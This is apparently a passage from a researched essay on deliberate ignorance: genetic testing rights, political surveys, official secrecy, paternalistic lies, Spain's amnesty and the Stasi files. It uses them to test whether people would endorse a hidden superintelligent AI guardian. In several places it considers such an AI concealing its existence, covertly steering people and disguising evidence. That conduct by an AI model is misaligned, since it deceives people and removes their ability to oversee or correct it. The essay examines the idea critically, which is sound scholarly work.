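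People often have obligations that others aren't entitled to enforce. Davies imagines a man, Joe, who learns that he is infertile and hides it from his wife, who wants children. Joe is acting wrongly, but that doesn't give his doctor permission to make him tell her. Doctors usually can't tell whether a patient's refusal is reasonable, and their power over patients makes pressure from them especially worrying. So Davies locates the right in the relationship between patients and medical institutions. It is strictly a right not to be told by professionals. A father who tells his daughter about his own genes doesn't violate it, even if she can work out something about hers.

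Davies notices an odd consequence. A patient can be obliged to find out more only if she already knows enough to see that ignorance is risky, so someone who knows nothing has no such obligation. He suggests that doctors could remind patients in general terms of the risks of refusing information, without telling them what they have declined.

#### How secure is the right in law?

Mirshekari and Zargari (2025), in *Critically Rethinking the Right Not to Know*, place the right in a legal "grey zone". International texts recognise it, but inconsistent rules make it hard to enforce. They overstate the law themselves when they quote Article 5(c) of the UNESCO declaration as requiring that the right "must be upheld". The declaration's wording is the weaker "should be respected".

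Mirshekari and Zargari also set out an argument that appeals to supporters of the right. The law lets competent adults refuse treatment even if they will die without it. If they may refuse something that important, surely they may refuse information. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a patient who refuses treatment has normally heard what is wrong with her and what will happen if she does nothing. Someone who refuses information may not understand what is at stake. The comparison therefore best supports a refusal of information when the patient has at least been told in general terms what she is turning down.

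They describe several justifications for the right, including the special burdens of genetic knowledge, natural rights and the protection of social stability. These don't all support the same right. If the right exists to protect someone from a burden, she can choose to bear it. But protecting social stability might give other people a reason to keep her ignorant against her will, and that would no longer be her right.

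### The difficulty of asking

A doctor who wants to respect a patient's wishes has to find out what they are, but asking can reveal something the patient would have preferred not to know. Suppose she has just found a dangerous variant and asks the patient, "Would you like to know what we found?" He can still decline the details, but he now knows that she found something.

Asking patients whether they want to know a result can reveal it if doctors ask after the test. If a laboratory finds a dangerous variant in 3 of every 100 patients and doctors ask only those three, each of them can work out that he carries one. If doctors instead ask all 100 before testing anyone, the question reveals nothing about any one patient, and a patient who says no still has a 3% chance of carrying a variant.

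This is why clinics ask beforehand. *The Right Not to Know in the Context of Genetic Testing*, a chapter in a book on personalised medicine, calls it essential to tell people about the right before testing starts. German doctors must do this, and a consent form from the German laboratory Bioscientia (2023) asks patients to confirm they know that they have a "comprehensive right not to know" and can revoke their consent at any time. Patients likewise use the ACMG's opt-out before the sample leaves the clinic.

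Asking early doesn't solve everything. Davies points out that some medical advice makes sense only for people with a particular condition, so a patient who receives it will guess what he has. Similarly, if a trial of a drug to prevent dementia admits only people with a certain risk marker, everyone admitted learns that they have it. Researchers can avoid this by also enrolling people without the marker and giving them a placebo, but this makes the trial larger and more expensive.

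Asking a neutral question about whether someone wants to know is hardest with relatives. The doctors in the *ABC* case could not ask the daughter neutrally, because they had no routine reason to contact her and she would have wondered why they were asking. A clinic can avoid this only by asking people about a general type of information at a time when it would be equally likely to ask whatever the information turned out to be. That requires people to know that such information might exist, even if they don't know whether it exists about them.

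### What the holder can do with the right

Someone who has the right not to know can release doctors and laboratories from their duty not to tell her. She can release them for some results and not others, as Watson did when he accepted every result except APOE, and she doesn't have to justify changing her mind.

The right not to know doesn't include a right to keep others from knowing, which is a matter of confidentiality and is covered separately in Article 10(1) of the Oviedo Convention. Nor does it oblige a patient to remain ignorant, or entitle a doctor to lie to her when she asks a direct question. A doctor who refused to give a patient her result because she had once said she didn't want it would be violating her right to know, and he could not defend himself by citing a right she had given up.

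A refusal of information can also go out of date. A separate rule in the Oviedo Convention requires doctors to take into account the wishes about treatment that a patient stated in advance and can no longer express. The Council of Europe adds that there may be grounds for not following those wishes if the patient stated them long ago and medicine has since advanced. Similarly, a woman who declined a result because the disease was incurable might well want it once a treatment existed. She can ask for it, but she may not hear about the treatment, so a clinic that still holds the result has good reason to tell all its patients in general terms that they can review their choices.

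Even in Germany, where a patient can have her genetic test result destroyed, she can change her mind later and take the test again, because her genes will be the same.

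## Do people want to be unaware of who governs or influences them?

The right not to know covers a person's own health and genes, whereas a hidden guardian's existence would be a fact about everyone's government. The closest evidence comes from studies of how much people want to know about politics, what they think of official secrets, and how they react when someone influences or deceives them for their own good. Many people are happy to leave decisions to somebody else, but that does not mean they want that person's existence kept from them, and it is easy to confuse the two in a survey.

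### Stealth democracy

Many Americans would rather not know all the details of how their government makes decisions, as the political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argued in *Stealth Democracy* (2002). From focus groups around the United States in 1997 and a national survey in 1998, they concluded that most people don't want to make political decisions or give much advice to those who do, and have strong feelings about few issues. On their account, people often seem to want more power for themselves when they mostly want to stop politicians from profiting at the public's expense.

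Theiss-Morse (2002), in *The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy*, gives the main results of the survey.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Elected officials should stop talking and act on important problems | 86% |
| Compromise is really just selling out one's principles | 60% |
| Government would run better if successful business people made the decisions | Nearly a third |
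| Government would run better if unelected, independent experts made the decisions | About the same |

Nearly half agreed with at least one of the last two statements, although ordinary people would have almost no way to hold such decision-makers to account. Theiss-Morse thinks this is because people overestimate how much they agree with each other. In the same survey, 80% believed that Americans widely agreed on the country's most important problem, but the most common answer, crime, came from only 6.5% of them. To people who think everyone wants the same things, governing looks like management, and politicians who argue look selfish.

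A defender of the hidden guardian could welcome all this, because the guardian would be the ideal unselfish expert and would do its job without bickering.

But Hibbing and Theiss-Morse named stealth democracy after stealth bombers, which are hard to see on radar although everyone knows they exist. In their account, people want to know that the government would become visible and accountable if they ever looked, even if they don't plan to. Theiss-Morse adds that people need assurance that those in charge care about them, would listen to a request and aren't profiting from their position. A hidden guardian couldn't give that assurance without revealing itself, and people who looked for the guardian wouldn't find it.

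After the attacks of September 11, 2001, trust in the American government rose to its highest level in forty years. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse point out that power was then moving towards the president, the military and appointed officials, who are less accountable than Congress. They take this as a sign that people want accountability to be unnecessary. But they accept that patriotism was the main cause of the rise, so the episode is weak evidence about what people want in normal times. It also doesn't show that people want to be unaware of who governs them, because Americans knew who their president was.

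#### Being ignored, and being heard

Having a say can make people less happy with a decision. In an experiment Theiss-Morse describes, she and Hibbing let some participants tell a self-interested decision-maker what they wanted. These participants were more upset by the outcome and the process than those who had no chance to speak. A defender of the guardian might conclude that it is kinder not to tell people about a power that will overrule them.

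The psychologist Tom Tyler and his colleagues had found the opposite in an Illinois traffic court. People who believed they had been able to present their case saw the judge's decision as more legitimate, even when it went against them. Theiss-Morse attributes the difference to people seeing judges as neutral and politicians as self-interested. If she is right, an impartial guardian would have a reason to reveal itself, because people would accept its decisions more readily if they could speak to it first.

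Theiss-Morse doesn't want to give Americans stealth democracy. She thinks they are willing to settle for it partly because they misunderstand democratic politics, and she wants schools to teach students how much ordinary people disagree. The endorsement claim is about an *informed* public, and she thinks a better-informed public would find out-of-sight government less attractive.

### Would people rather be left out?

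Other political scientists doubt that most people want so little to do with politics. In *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?*, Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010) accept that many Americans agree with the statements in the table, but argue that people would settle for stealth democracy because they have given up hope of getting anything better.

According to the stealth account, people get involved only to keep politicians honest, so they should lose interest when politics becomes cleaner. If corruption is what puts them off, they should become more interested. In 2008 Neblo and colleagues asked 404 Americans how interested they would be in getting involved if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and how interested if these had more. About 62% said they would be more interested if politics were cleaner and less interested if it were dirtier. Only 8% gave the opposite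 answers, which the stealth account predicts, and 30% gave the same answer to both questions. Everyone saw both questions on one screen in the same order, which may have encouraged contrasting answers, but it is hard to see why that would make one contrast about eight times as common as the other.

They also tried to find out whether people would turn up to discuss issues with each other or with officials. In a 2006 survey, 83% of respondents were at least somewhat interested in such sessions. In a separate study that year, they invited random samples of people in 13 congressional districts to discuss immigration online with their own member of Congress. About 65% agreed in principle, and 34% of those assigned to a session attended it. At those rates, about 22% of the people invited would have attended if everyone who agreed had been assigned a session. As with testing for Huntington's disease,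 more people expressed interest than followed through. Still, 22% is a lot for a supposedly indifferent public, given that taking part meant answering four surveys, reading background material and being online for an hour at a fixed time.

In the survey about hypothetical sessions, younger people, people on lower incomes and members of racial minorities were more interested in taking part than others, although they are usually less active in politics. So low turnout at elections doesn't show that nonvoters want to be left out.

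The real invitation also produced two results that don't fit the stealth account well. People who trusted the government more were more willing to attend, although they should have been the most content to leave it alone. So were people who agreed more strongly with the stealth statements. Neblo and colleagues suggest that an invitation from their own representative persuaded these people that at least one politician might want to listen. They argue that a wish to tell a politician off wouldn't explain why the same attitudes made people less interested than others in an imaginary meeting with a member of Congress.

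#### Agreeing with both sides

Neblo and colleagues also wrote statements that covered the same subjects as the stealth items from the opposite point of view.

| Subject | Agreed with the stealth version | Agreed with the opposite version |
|---|---|---|
| Debate among officials | 66% (they should stop talking and act) | 92% (they should debate thoroughly before major changes) |
| Compromise | 43% (it is selling out) | 83% (it matters in a diverse country) |

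Many people agreed with both versions, perhaps because they had different things in mind. It is reasonable to like honest debate and be sick of pointless bickering. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with polls about a hidden guardian. A majority might agree that they would rather not worry about who is really in charge, and a larger majority might agree that people should know who governs them.

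Both sides may be partly right. An hour with a member of Congress is a novelty, and someone who enjoyed it might still not want to spend an evening every week on immigration policy. Which side is closer to the truth doesn't matter much for the endorsement claim, because in either account, people aren't asking for a government that they couldn't find if they looked.

### Inattention is not a wish for concealment

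In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, based on surveys in 48 markets, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. Many of them said the news was bad for their mood or that there was too much of it.

These people know the news exists and can go back to it whenever they like. They also leave everyone else free to read it. The table compares their situation with others that might look similar.

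| | Does she know who is in charge? | Can she find out what they are doing? | Can other people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She ignores the news | Yes, at least roughly | Yes | Yes |
| She leaves decisions to known experts | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Her elected government keeps one operation secret | Yes | Not about that operation, unless it comes out | Only insiders |
| She lives under a hidden guardian | No | No | No |

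One way to tell inattention from a wish for concealment is to ask how someone would react if the information became unavailable. A man who never reads about his local council might be furious if it began to meet in secret. He would lose the ability to check what it does, and he may have been relying on his neighbours and the local paper to check for him.

People can value the ability to look even if they hardly ever use it, just as they pay for insurance they hope never to use. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse found something similar in politics, where the people they describe expect to leave government alone but still want to know that they could intervene. A defender of the guardian could reply that people who hardly ever look can't value the ability very much, and that may be true of some people.

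### When a problem seems too complicated

Some experiments on why people avoid political information offer better evidence for the guardian's defender. Shepherd and Kay, in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), propose that ignorance can sustain itself. When people don't understand a social problem, they feel that they depend on the government to deal with it. Depending on a government they distrust is uncomfortable, so they trust it more. They then avoid information that might damage that trust, and so don't learn about the problem.

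The two psychologists tested parts of this chain in several small studies. They gave 48 students either a simple or a technical description of two experimental energy sources. Students who read the technical version understood less but trusted the authorities more to manage the technology (6.31 versus 5.39 on a nine-point scale). In a second study, with 46 students and a description of biofuel, the technical version again increased trust, and it also made students see the public as more dependent on the government.

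Shepherd and Kay asked 163 Americans how complicated they found the management of natural resources, then told them that the United States had either 40 or 240 years of recoverable oil left. People who found the subject more complicated were more inclined to avoid learning about the shortage, but only if they had been told the more urgent figure of 40 years.

Another study, done in the aftermath of a recession, had 197 Americans read either a simple or a complicated account of the economy, then asked which articles about the economy they would like to read. Among the people the recession had affected most, those who had read the complicated account were more likely to avoid articles with negative or vague headlines, but not those with positive headlines. Among the people the recession had affected least, the complicated account made them more willing to read negative articles.

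The last study tested the whole chain on 58 Canadians. As before, they read a simple or a complicated account of the economy.

| Average score | After the simple account | After the complicated account |
|---|---|---|
| Things they could do to get through the recession (out of 18) | 7.23 | 5.07 |
| Dependence on the government (1 to 9) | 3.64 | 4.83 |
| Trust in the government to manage the economy (1 to 9) | 3.66 | 4.94 |
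| Wish to avoid information about the economy (1 to 7) | 2.40 | 3.12 |

Even after the complicated account, the average wish to avoid information was below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so people still leaned towards wanting to know. The study is also small. It shows fairly directly that the complicated account changed each of the four scores, but the order of the chain depends on a statistical model of 58 people's answers. That model fitted the data better than two alternatives did, which supports the order but doesn't prove it.

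Shepherd and Kay's findings support the endorsement claim better than the medical evidence does. People who avoided medical information tended to trust the medical system less, but Shepherd and Kay's participants avoided information when they trusted the authority more. A superintelligent AI that runs the world would be extremely complicated, so people who learned of one might well feel helpless, decide to trust it and prefer not to learn much about it.

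But they could only do this if they knew about the guardian. Shepherd and Kay's participants took comfort in believing that a government they knew about had things under control. Someone who has never heard of the guardian can't be reassured by it, and will go on relying on politicians who may not be in charge.

In the experiments, a simple explanation of the economy reduced the wish to avoid information compared with a complicated explanation of the same economy, at least among the people most affected. If an informed public is one that understands its situation reasonably well, it should be less prone to this kind of avoidance than the participants who read the complicated version. People also did not avoid good news, and a benevolent guardian would presumably want them to see its existence as good news.

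### Official secrets

Governments already keep secrets from their citizens, and some citizens approve. In *Why So Secretive?* (2020), the political scientist Myrick studied what Americans think of covert action, meaning operations abroad that their government doesn't acknowledge.

Opinion polls suggest that people dislike being unaware of who governs or influences them. In a 2012 poll of 1,000 adults about how far the United States should go to stop Iran from producing a nuclear weapon, more people supported direct military action than covert action. But a poll can't show whether people oppose covert action because it is secret or because they expect it to fail or to involve unsavoury methods.

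Myrick ran three survey experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. Every participant read about two imaginary crises, one involving a brutal dictator and the other a civil war that was about to spread. In one crisis the American government told the public about its operation, and in the other it kept the operation completely secret. Participants rated their approval, learned whether the operation had succeeded or failed, and then rated their approval again.

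People approved of secret operations somewhat less than open ones before they knew the result. Once they knew it, their approval depended far more on whether the operation had succeeded than on whether it had been secret. Myrick concludes that Americans have only a weak preference for transparency in foreign policy and are willing to trade it for success. She also tested whether people minded secrecy more when the operation used military force, when most of the public opposed it, or when military experts agreed that secrecy wouldn't affect the outcome. People still cared mostly about the result, though the evidence that they valued openness for its own sake was clearest when secrecy had no obvious advantage.

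These experiments come closer to testing the endorsement claim than studies of news avoidance do. Participants learned that a government had hidden something from the public, and many approved because it had worked. A defender could reasonably say that an informed public might judge the guardian the same way.

Myrick's participants, however, were judging a single operation by a government that they knew about and could vote out, and they could rely on the survey to tell them whether it had succeeded. People who are unaware of a guardian can't judge its results, and people who learn of an all-powerful one may have no independent way to check what it tells them about those results. Approving of a secret operation after hearing that it succeeded is also different from agreeing in advance to be kept unaware, whatever happens.

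People's acceptance of secrecy also depends on the reason for it. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick, 2023), a later survey experiment on American adults, found that people were generally averse to secret talks between governments. They accepted secrecy more readily if it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less readily if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. People might accept a guardian's reason for hiding if it hid to preserve their feeling of control, but hiding because they would object to its rule would be the kind of secrecy they liked least.

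### Influence that people don't notice

Besides keeping a secret, the guardian would have to steer people without their noticing. The closest thing researchers have studied is the nudge, a change in how choices are presented that makes people more likely to choose well without removing any options.

Gidon Felsen, Noah Castelo and Peter Reiner compared open and covert nudges in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy* (2013). They asked people to choose between an option that came with a programme to improve their decisions and a neutral option that didn't. They described the programme to some people as working through conscious thought and to others as working unconsciously, but kept the descriptions otherwise identical. Overall, people liked the programme better when it worked through conscious thought, and those who saw its influence as conscious were more likely to feel that their decisions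 would still be authentic. The strength of the preference varied between situations.

The influence was "covert" only in that it bypassed conscious thought. The participants had read about the programme and could turn it down. Similarly, a person might happily join a company knowing that its canteen puts the salad at eye level and that she won't notice the effect at lunch. People under a hidden guardian never agree to the arrangement, so the support that covert nudges received can't simply be carried over to the guardian. The objections to covert nudges might well be stronger if people couldn't find out about the programme at all.

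### Lies for a person's own good

In *Community Standards of Deception* (2022), the behavioural scientist Emma Levine found that people consider deception ethical, and want others to deceive them, when they think it prevents unnecessary harm, meaning that the truth would hurt and do no good. A familiar example is a comforting lie to someone who is dying.

This is probably the most useful finding in the section for a defender of the guardian. If news of an all-powerful protector would be painful and useless, then by Levine's standard people might want to be spared it. But her cases are mostly small and personal. The person who tells the lie usually knows the listener, and the truth is usually about one moment or one life. A lifelong deception about who runs the world is very different. The truth about the guardian probably wouldn't be useless either. People might want to ask it for help, object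 to what it was doing, or stop spending their lives on problems it would solve anyway.

People are less forgiving when the liar has only assumed that a lie is best for them. Matthew Lupoli, Emma Levine and Adam Greenberg call these "paternalistic lies". In their seven studies with 2,260 participants, published in 2018, people appreciated lies that plainly left them better off but resented lies whose benefit depended on the liar's guess about what they wanted. They doubted the liar's intentions, felt that the lie violated their autonomy, and thought the liar had misjudged their preferences. They resented the lie even when it got them the outcome they preferred. Liars who explained their good intentions reduced the resentment but didn't remove it.

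The hidden guardian's concealment looks more like a paternalistic lie than a lie with a clear benefit, because people differ over how much they want to know about how the world is arranged. In the German and Spanish surveys, respondents were split about evenly on whether they would want to know if there is life after death. An all-knowing guardian might know what each person wants, but it couldn't satisfy everyone by staying hidden.

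The guardian might not need to lie, since it could keep quiet, and people may well judge silence less harshly than a false statement. But to stay hidden from people who were actively looking, it would probably have to remove or disguise evidence, which is hard to distinguish from deception.

### Leaving a simulated life

In his 2010 paper *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students more or less directly whether they would choose to remain ignorant of how their world works. He reversed a famous thought experiment by Robert Nozick, who asked whether you would plug into a machine that gave you any experiences you liked. De Brigard asked the students to imagine that they were already plugged in. A stranger comes to the door and explains that their whole life so far has been a simulation. They can leave for their real life or stay, in which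 case the operators will erase their memory of the conversation.

Different students learned different things about their real lives.

| What they learned about their real life | Share who chose to stay |
|---|---|
| They are a prisoner in a maximum-security jail | 87% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Nothing | 46% |

So about half of these students, once informed, would choose to go back to not knowing, even if a life of luxury was waiting outside. This supports the endorsement claim, because they know the truth about their world and accept that they will lose that knowledge.

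It is less clear that people *want* to lose the memory, because the students couldn't both stay and remember. Someone who chose to stay may have been thinking of her family and friends, and may have accepted losing the memory to be with them. De Brigard suggested that people tend to stick with the life they already have. If so, people who already knew about a guardian might prefer to go on knowing for the same reason.

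The numbers also depend a great deal on the details of the story. Changing one fact about the life outside raised the share who stayed from 50% to 87%, and the groups of students were small. The simulation in the story has no ruler and doesn't protect the students or steer them towards anything, so their answers can't show whether they would mind if it did.

Each student also chose only for herself, so deciding to stay was not a request that the operators keep the truth from other people in the machine. About half of the students who knew nothing about the life outside would have left, and a hidden guardian gives nobody that option.

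### Attitudes to AI

People say they want to know when AI is involved. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, and 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. About 53% had little or no confidence that they could tell. So at least some people want to know but doubt they could tell for themselves.

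This counts somewhat against the endorsement claim, because knowing that an AI secretly runs the world seems more important than knowing that an AI drew a picture. But the question was general, and it is easy to tell an interviewer that something is important. Such broad statements have poorly predicted whether people look at a particular piece of information when it is offered. Many people may also have been thinking of scams and fake news, where the danger is that someone means them harm. The guardian is benevolent by definition, and Pew's question doesn't show how people would feel about an AI that hid itself with good intentions.

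The Future of Life Institute's online survey, which accompanies Max Tegmark's book, is much closer to the subject. Tegmark asks readers whether they want superintelligence at all, who should be in control if it arrives, and which of his twelve futures they prefer. One is the protector god, an AI that looks after people and hides. When he wrote up the results, 14,866 people had answered.

The respondents chose to take part, and many presumably found the survey because they were already interested in AI or in the book. Even with a sample this large, a high share picking the protector god would be weak evidence of what the public as a whole prefers.

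Support for the protector god would also be hard to interpret as support for secrecy. Someone might choose it because it makes people happy and interferes very little, and regard the hiding as a drawback. Comparing its share with that of the benevolent dictator, whose rule is public, wouldn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the dictator also enforces strict rules. A reader who preferred the protector god might be choosing freedom from those rules.

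None of the other studies here surveyed people about a hidden ruler of any kind, and none surveyed a representative sample on whether they would accept rule or guidance by an AI that hid its existence.

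## Can a whole public have good reason to choose ignorance together?

People who decline a test result usually do so for their own sake. But news that comes at the wrong moment can leave a whole group worse off, and then every member has a reason to want it held back. This is probably the best argument that ignorance can be a shared good. It matters to the endorsement claim because a hidden guardian would keep its secret from everyone.

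### How early news can hurt everyone

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, worked out how this can happen when people trade or share risks, and economists now call it the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose two people each hold 100, and both know that one of them is about to lose everything. Each is equally likely to be the one who does. Each person's well-being is the square root of his wealth, so the first 50 is worth more to him than the second, and he dislikes risk.

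Before they learn who the loser is, people can agree to share whatever is left. If they learn first, there is no agreement, because someone who knows he is safe has no selfish reason to share.

| | Lucky person ends with | Unlucky person ends with | Expected utility for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share first, then learn | 50 | 50 | √50 = 7.07 |
| Learn first | 100 | 0 | (√100 + √0) / 2 = 5 |

Both therefore want the news withheld until they have agreed. Each would give up as much as 25 of his 50 to ensure this, because the square root of the remaining 25 is 5, which is what he can expect if the news comes first. Hirshleifer similarly concluded that a community of people who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

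Good's theorem doesn't apply to these two because it is about a person deciding alone. Here the news also reaches the other person and changes what he is willing to agree to, so either of them could want it delayed without being anxious or weak-willed.

The agreement breaks down if one of them can look secretly. If he learns that he is safe, he refuses to share and keeps 100, but if he learns that he will lose, he shares and ends up with 50. As long as the other person suspects nothing, the cheat's expected utility rises from 7.07 to 8.54, and the other person's falls to 3.54. In Hirshleifer's model, too, private knowledge can be very profitable for its owner while adding nothing to what the group has. So besides wanting ignorance, the two need a way to stop each other from looking.

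The problem disappears if they agree to split what is left before the news comes out, because the news then can't change what either of them gets. Hirshleifer thought it more realistic to assume that people have made the trades they want before news comes out, and in that case he found no general reason for them to want it suppressed. His argument therefore supports delaying news until people have made those trades, but not keeping it secret permanently.

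The news might also be useful, if an early warning would let the unlucky person save some of his wealth. If he could save more than about 17 of his 100, both people would rather hear the news at once than share in ignorance. They would do better still to agree to share first and then hear the news, because they could split what he saved as well. Hirshleifer similarly accepts that when people can use news to change what they produce, they have to weigh that gain against the extra risk.

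Finally, the two have to see their chances in roughly the same way. If each was more than about 71% sure that the other would lose, neither would agree to share, and the news would have no agreement to spoil. Hirshleifer points out that people who disagree may even pay too much to find out the truth. His example is a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. The owners may put up the money if each is convinced that his own horse will win.

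### Genetic tests and insurance

Hirshleifer's argument applies fairly directly to genetic tests, though he didn't discuss them. People who don't know their genetic risks can pool them by buying insurance at a common price. If everyone's results came out before they bought insurance, insurers could charge people with bad results more or turn them away. So before anyone knows their results, they might all prefer that nobody find out until everyone is insured, even if none of them is afraid of bad news.

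But they have other ways to protect themselves. They could buy long-term cover before taking the test, which is like agreeing to share before hearing who will lose. A government could also forbid insurers to use the results. People who privately knew they were at high risk might then buy more cover than others and push up the price, much as the person who secretly looks gains at the other's expense.

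Many test results are also useful. For a woman with a BRCA mutation, the chance to prevent cancer may matter far more than cheaper insurance. The case for shared ignorance is stronger for an incurable disease such as Huntington's, but even then people who know their result seem to plan differently from those who don't.

A defender of the hidden guardian could try the same argument. If people knew which of them the guardian meant to rescue, those people might stop contributing to insurance and charity, leaving everyone else less protected. That could be a good reason for the guardian to keep its plans secret, but not to hide its existence, because knowing that it exists doesn't tell anyone whether they will be rescued. In the example, both people know that a loss is coming, know what they are choosing not to hear, and agree to wait.

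Groups can also agree to ignorance for the sake of fairness. Science News' *Deliberate ignorance is useful in certain circumstances, researchers say* mentions research from 2000 on orchestras that used a screen to stop music directors from seeing who was auditioning. The researchers reported that substantially more women won places as a result. The directors knew that the screen was there and what it was for.

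### Spain's pact of forgetting

Whole countries have also chosen to leave parts of their past unexamined. Hertwig and Ellerbrock (2022), in *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation*, cite the historian Christian Meier's argument that ancient societies usually preferred to forget after a conflict. Victims, perpetrators and those who had gone along with the perpetrators had to live together again, and investigating old crimes might have kept them fighting forever. Only the defeated leaders therefore had to answer for them. The opposite view, that people must remember past crimes to avoid repeating them, gained influence with the French Revolution and now seems more common.

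Spain is the best-known modern example of the older approach. Francisco Franco ruled as dictator from 1939 until he died in 1975. According to *Spain*, a profile by the International Commission on Missing Persons, parliament passed an amnesty in 1977, immediately after democratic elections. The amnesty lifted penalties against opponents of the dictatorship and protected the regime's officials from prosecution for human rights violations. *1977 Spanish Amnesty Law* gives the vote as 296 in favour and 2 against, with 18 abstentions, and calls the law the clearest expression of Spain's "pact of forgetting". This was an understanding between the main parties of the left and right not to confront the dictatorship's legacy.

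The argument for such a pact is a little like Hirshleifer's. Two sides may be willing to build a democracy together as long as neither has to worry about whom an investigation would ruin. If the names come out first, people who expect to go to prison have a reason to resist democracy, and their victims may find it harder to sit in parliament with them. ICMP describes the pact as one of the pillars of Spain's transition and says it had broad support for a generation.

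The two people in the example face the same risk, but Spain's pact harmed some people much more than others. Many families still don't have the remains of relatives who were victims of Franco's repression, often because the bodies lie in mass graves. These families knew which side they had been on without an investigation. When politicians agreed to leave the past alone, they gave up something that mattered more to these families than to most other Spaniards.

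A country can also grant an amnesty and still find out what happened, but in Spain the amnesty has served as a reason not to investigate as well as not to prosecute.

Spain has since reversed part of the pact. In 2007, under a Socialist government, parliament passed the Historical Memory Act, which required the central government to help find, exhume and identify the missing. The Democratic Memory Law followed in October 2022. *Democratising and decolonising Spain* reports that this law created a public prosecutor's office to investigate violations during the civil war and the dictatorship. International IDEA's *Democratic Memory law approved by parliament* (2022) adds that the law provides for a national database to identify people in mass graves and bans organisations that glorify the Franco regime.

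The 2022 law committed Spain to finding out much more about the past but left in force the 1977 amnesty, which still protects the perpetrators from punishment. Bianet's *Spain’s difficulties in facing Franco* argues that legal and institutional barriers still keep victims from truth and justice. The World Organisation Against Torture wants Spain to repeal the amnesty.

It is hard to say whether the pact was worth it. Spain became a democracy, but nobody knows whether an investigation in 1977 would have prevented that. A London School of Economics article (2023) treats Spain as an emblematic example of a successful European democracy still deeply scarred by its authoritarian past. Even if the pact was right at the time, it may have become less useful as democracy grew more secure, just as the two people in the example no longer need ignorance once they have agreed to share.

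Spain's Pact of Forgetting didn't require people to forget that Franco had ruled them. Members of parliament voted on the amnesty openly, and anyone could read it and object. Younger Spaniards, who had never agreed to it, could therefore press for changes. If the politicians of 1977 had hidden the whole dictatorship, those younger Spaniards wouldn't have known there was anything to reconsider.

### The Stasi files

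Germany did nearly the opposite after the East German state collapsed in 1989. It opened the records of the secret police and let each person decide whether to look.

Hertwig and Ellerbrock, a psychologist and a historian, describe how the Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) tapped phones, planted bugs and followed people on a massive scale. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and about 200,000 unofficial informants, although researchers dispute both figures. Informants could be colleagues, friends or relatives, and people often did not know who was informing on them.

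East German civil rights campaigners pressed for access to the Stasi files, but several prominent West German politicians opposed this. Helmut Schmidt, a former West German chancellor, thought it would have been best if the files had burned. The parliament of reunified Germany sided with the campaigners and passed the Stasi Records Act in December 1991. The act's first purpose, in the English text from the authority that took charge of the files (BStU 2024), is to let people find out how the Stasi influenced their lives.

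The act also bars anyone from harming the legitimate interests of others by disclosing information or letting someone inspect the records, according to iuscomp's translation, *Stasi Files Act*. Bundesarchiv's *Access for private individuals* explains that people who want to see their own files must prove their identity and can get the form by phone, online or from an office. People the Stasi watched pay nothing to see their files, while its former employees pay €76.69, according to FIM-Portal's official guide to the service, *Akteneinsicht in Unterlagen des ehemaligen DDR-Staatssicherheitsdienstes*.

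The officials who ran the archive thought people should look. One of them, Roland Jahn, had read his own file. As Hertwig and Ellerbrock recount, he learned that a tutor's report had led to his expulsion from university, and that his lawyer had been informing on him while he was in prison. He said that the Stasi had taken away his self-determination and that knowing this helped him get his life back. He is one of the few people in this literature who found out that a hidden power had been steering his life, and he was glad to know. But the Stasi was persecuting him, so we can't tell from his reaction how he would have felt about secret help.

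#### How many people have looked?

Nobody knows how many people the Stasi kept files on, partly because it destroyed many of the files. To estimate how many people have chosen not to see theirs, Hertwig and Ellerbrock used a representative survey of 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany and were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. About 42% thought there might be a file on them, 15% were sure there wasn't, and 43% didn't know. Of the 973 who thought there might be one, only 277 (28%) had applied to see it.

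Hertwig and Ellerbrock estimate from this that the archive would have received about 5.25 million applications if every East German adult who suspected a file had asked for it. By the end of 2020 it had received about 2.17 million, including about 408,000 from West Germany. Excluding those from West Germany, about a third of the potential applicants had applied, fairly close to the 28% in the survey.

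So more people have probably stayed away than have applied, but not necessarily all of them did so to avoid knowing. The 42% includes people who thought there was "perhaps" a file, and some of them may not have cared enough to check. The archive also found no documents for about two-fifths of applications. Hertwig and Ellerbrock call their calculation "back-of-the-envelope" and accept that deliberate ignorance is only one reason for not reading a file.

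Interest in the Stasi files has also continued. DPA International's *Thousands of Germans access Stasi files, 35 years after reunification* (2025) reports that the archive received 16,213 applications from citizens in the first half of 2025.

#### Why the volunteers hadn't looked

Hertwig and Ellerbrock also surveyed 134 volunteers who thought the Stasi had kept a file on them but had never applied to see it. The volunteers typically picked about five reasons from a list of 15. These are the ten most common reasons, followed by two less common ones.

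| Reason for not looking | Share of volunteers |
|---|---|
| The information isn't relevant now | 78.4% |
| A colleague might have been an informant | 58.2% |
| A friend or relative might have been an informant | 54.5% |
| It might affect their ability to trust people | 44.0% |
| Applying involves too much bureaucracy | 40.3% |
| They already know what the file contains | 38.8% |
| It is wrong to see East Germany only in terms of the Stasi | 38.1% |
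| They might lose confidence in their judgement of people | 30.6% |
| The information may not be accurate | 29.1% |
| They want to avoid difficult decisions | 27.6% |
| They know people who regretted reading theirs | 22.4% |
| It would remind them of their own shameful behaviour | 8.2% |

The volunteers' most common reason was that the information wasn't relevant, but most who said this seem to have cared what it might reveal. Of these 105 people, all but one gave another reason as well, and 73 mentioned that someone close to them might have been an informant. Hertwig and Ellerbrock interviewed 22 other people at length, and one man used the words "relevance" or "relevant" 21 times, meaning that the file couldn't change the past. He also said that knowing who had informed on him could "haunt you for a lifetime" and destroy friendships, so the information clearly did matter to him.

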